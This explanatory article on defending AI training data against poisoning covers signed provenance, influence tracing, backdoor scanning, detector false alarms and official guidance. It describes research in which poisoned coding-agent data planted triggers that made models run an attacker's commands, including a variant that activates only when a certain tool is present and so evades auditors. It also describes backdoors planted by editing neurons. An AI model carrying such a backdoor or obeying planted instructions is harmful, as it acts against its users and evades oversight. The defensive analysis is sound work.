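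Rewriting billions of pages also takes a lot of computing, and the rewriting model may introduce new errors. It could replace dialect and unusual writing with standard prose, making the training data less varied even where there was no poison to remove.

### What a signed history can prove

A provenance record lists where data came from and who has changed it. NSA recommends keeping one that is signed and append-only, meaning that people can add entries but not alter old ones. It works roughly like this:

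1. The curator calculates a hash of the dataset and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
2. Anyone who changes the data signs the new version, and the record keeps the entry for the old one.
3. Each entry can include a hash of the entry before it, so that altering an old entry makes the later hashes wrong.
4. The developer checks the record before training. If the check fails, NSA advises stopping the training run and auditing the whole database.

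A valid signature proves that the data hasn't changed since someone with the right key signed it, but not that the data was clean at the time. If the curator signs a poisoned dataset, users can verify only that their copy matches the poisoned original. Similarly, if an AI agent visits a malicious website and follows the instructions on the page, even an accurate log of that session is poisoned training data.

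A signature also doesn't prove that the key's owner made it. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how attackers hijacked publishing credentials in June 2026 and released malicious versions of 32 software packages. The packages had SLSA signatures, which are meant to show that software came from a trusted build process. Someone who stole a curator's key could sign a poisoned dataset in the same way.

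Signatures help even less when the publisher is the attacker. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, Microsoft, November 2026) warns that poisoned post-training datasets and poisoned models can cause coding agents to run an attacker's commands. A developer can use a signature to confirm that such a dataset is exactly what the publisher uploaded, but not that it is safe.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who publishes a finished model. They fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on about 2,400 ordinary records of coding agents at work and either 600 or 1,200 poisoned ones. Each poisoned record had a clean counterpart without the trigger, which taught the model to behave normally otherwise. The trigger could be in a file that the agent read during a task, so the user didn't have to type it.

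This fine-tuning made the models worse at coding, so the researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. That restored most or all of the lost ability but left the backdoor in place. When the trigger was present, the smaller model issued the attacker's command 96.2% of the time and the larger one 83.8%.

Anyone who could read the fine-tuning data would probably have noticed the attack. After 600 poisoned records and their clean counterparts were added, about one record in six was poisoned, so a random sample of 20 would include at least one poisoned record 97% of the time. The poisoned records were also easy to spot because they included reasoning in which the agent acknowledged the trigger. Without that reasoning, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time on unfamiliar coding projects. But a user who downloads only the finished model never sees these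 records. Syros and colleagues also cite research where a poisoned model's reasoning looked completely innocent, so future attacks may be harder to notice.

Provenance records are more useful for limiting damage after a source turns out to be poisoned, because the developer can identify every dataset and model that used it. NIST describes a sensible order, in which developers first clean the data and then use provenance and integrity checks to protect the cleaned data.

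### Tracing a bad answer to its source

When a model gives a suspicious answer, the simplest way to look for the cause is to search the training data for distinctive phrases from the answer. Waight and colleagues found Chinese state media in training data by looking for long matching passages. But a text search can miss paraphrases, and a matching document may not have caused the answer.

Influence methods try to estimate how much each training item contributed. For any piece of text, a program can calculate the small change to the model's weights that would most increase the text's probability. This is called a gradient, g. Training on a document pushes the weights roughly in the direction of that document's gradient. A simple influence score therefore compares it with the gradient of the suspicious answer:

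influence of a document ≈ g(answer) · g(document)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. The score is high when training on the document would also make the answer more likely. More accurate methods adjust for how the weights affect one another.

Calculating a gradient for every document takes about as much computing as training on the whole dataset once, so a developer would probably have to find candidates with a text search and then score only those. Attackers can also use influence estimates. NIST mentions research that used them to design poisoned training examples.

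An influence score is only an estimate. The direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected documents and see whether the bad answer disappears. This is practical for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining. Tracing also needs a bad answer to start from, and a backdoor produces none until somebody supplies the trigger.

### Testing the finished model

Guessing triggers is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. AI News reports that Microsoft researchers have developed a scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their training data and on unusual patterns in their attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words affect the next one. An attacker might be able to reduce the memorisation by using many varied examples instead of repeating a few.

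A poisoned model can outscore a clean one on ordinary performance tests, so a user who chooses by score may pick the one with the backdoor. Excluding runs that timed out, the larger backdoored model in *Kerkoporta* scored 57.8% on a test of command-line tasks after the extra reinforcement learning, compared with 51.3% for the clean version.

Testers can also miss a backdoor that depends on the software around the model. Syros and colleagues trained another version to respond to the trigger only if the agent's software offered a particular tool. Given the trigger, the larger model issued the attacker's command in 95% of tests with the tool and in none without it. An auditor who knew the trigger could still have missed the backdoor by using software that lacked the tool. This version also issued the command in 5% of tests that had the tool but no trigger, so repeated tests with the tool might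 have exposed the backdoor.

A model can contain a backdoor even if its training data is clean. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker can plant a backdoor in an agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. According to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the technique is called Lazarus and requires no retraining. Auditing the training data wouldn't reveal the backdoor, but Microsoft found that frontier AI agents can identify the unusual edits. If the original developer had published a hash of the model, users could also detect an edited copy because its hash wouldn't match.

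Later training may not remove a backdoor that these tests miss. Besides the experiments described earlier, Microsoft cites Anthropic research in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors.

### False alarms and lost data

Poison is so rare in web data that even an accurate detector would mostly flag honest text. Suppose a detector catches 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest ones. If 250 of a billion documents were poisoned, it would flag about 240 of them, along with about a million honest ones. A person checking the flagged documents would have to read about 4,200 for each poisoned one.

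Deleting all the flagged documents without checking them could do more harm than losing a random 0.1% of a large dataset, which would hardly matter. Detectors flag unusual text, so they are likely to make more mistakes on dialects, small languages and unpopular opinions. If a detector trained mostly on English wrongly flagged 20% of the documents in a small language, the overall error rate would barely change, but a model would have a fifth fewer documents from which to learn that language.

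Small languages are also easier to saturate with poisoned text, so people who build models for them most need screening, but they are also harmed most by its mistakes. Developers should at least measure how much text each filter removes by language and dialect. Where the loss is large, they could ask speakers of the language to review the flagged documents, or give those documents less weight instead of deleting them.

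### Official guidance and the law

NSA's guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their work, such as government agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends using hashes and signatures, screening data for anomalies and regularly auditing it for bias. It advises organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data to avoid using it until there is a better way to establish trust. For developers of large models, NSA acknowledges that filtering is "a best-effort endeavor" and that it can't prescribe precise methods.

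It also advises organisations to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. A supplier who never looks for poison could truthfully certify this, so NSA's suggestion that suppliers provide evidence that their filters work is more useful. For example, a developer could insert harmless test documents at the start of its data processing and report how many reached the end, much as Graf and colleagues did with planted comments.

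Some of the advice helps only against crude attacks. The NSA suggests that a gradual decline in a model's performance is more likely to come from changes in the data it receives, while an abrupt change is more likely to come from an attack. But a backdoor or a slight preference for one company may cause no visible decline.

The European Union's AI Act will require protection against poisoning for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and of pretrained components, but it doesn't prescribe a method. A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

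### How much developers should disclose

Outsiders often can't tell how well a company screens its data, because few developers publish as much as the Olmo team did. Such openness can also help attackers, though nobody has measured how much. Access to the Olmo filters did little to help planted comments survive, so attackers would probably benefit more from knowing which websites get through the filters.

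Openness helps defenders. Graf and colleagues could estimate how likely comments were to be included only because the Olmo filters were public, and Waight and colleagues needed an open dataset to count documents that matched state media. A developer could publish its sources and general methods after training but keep future collection dates and some of its checks private. Independent auditors could inspect the private parts under a confidentiality agreement. The private checks should still work against an attacker who learns about them, since an employee or contractor could leak the details.
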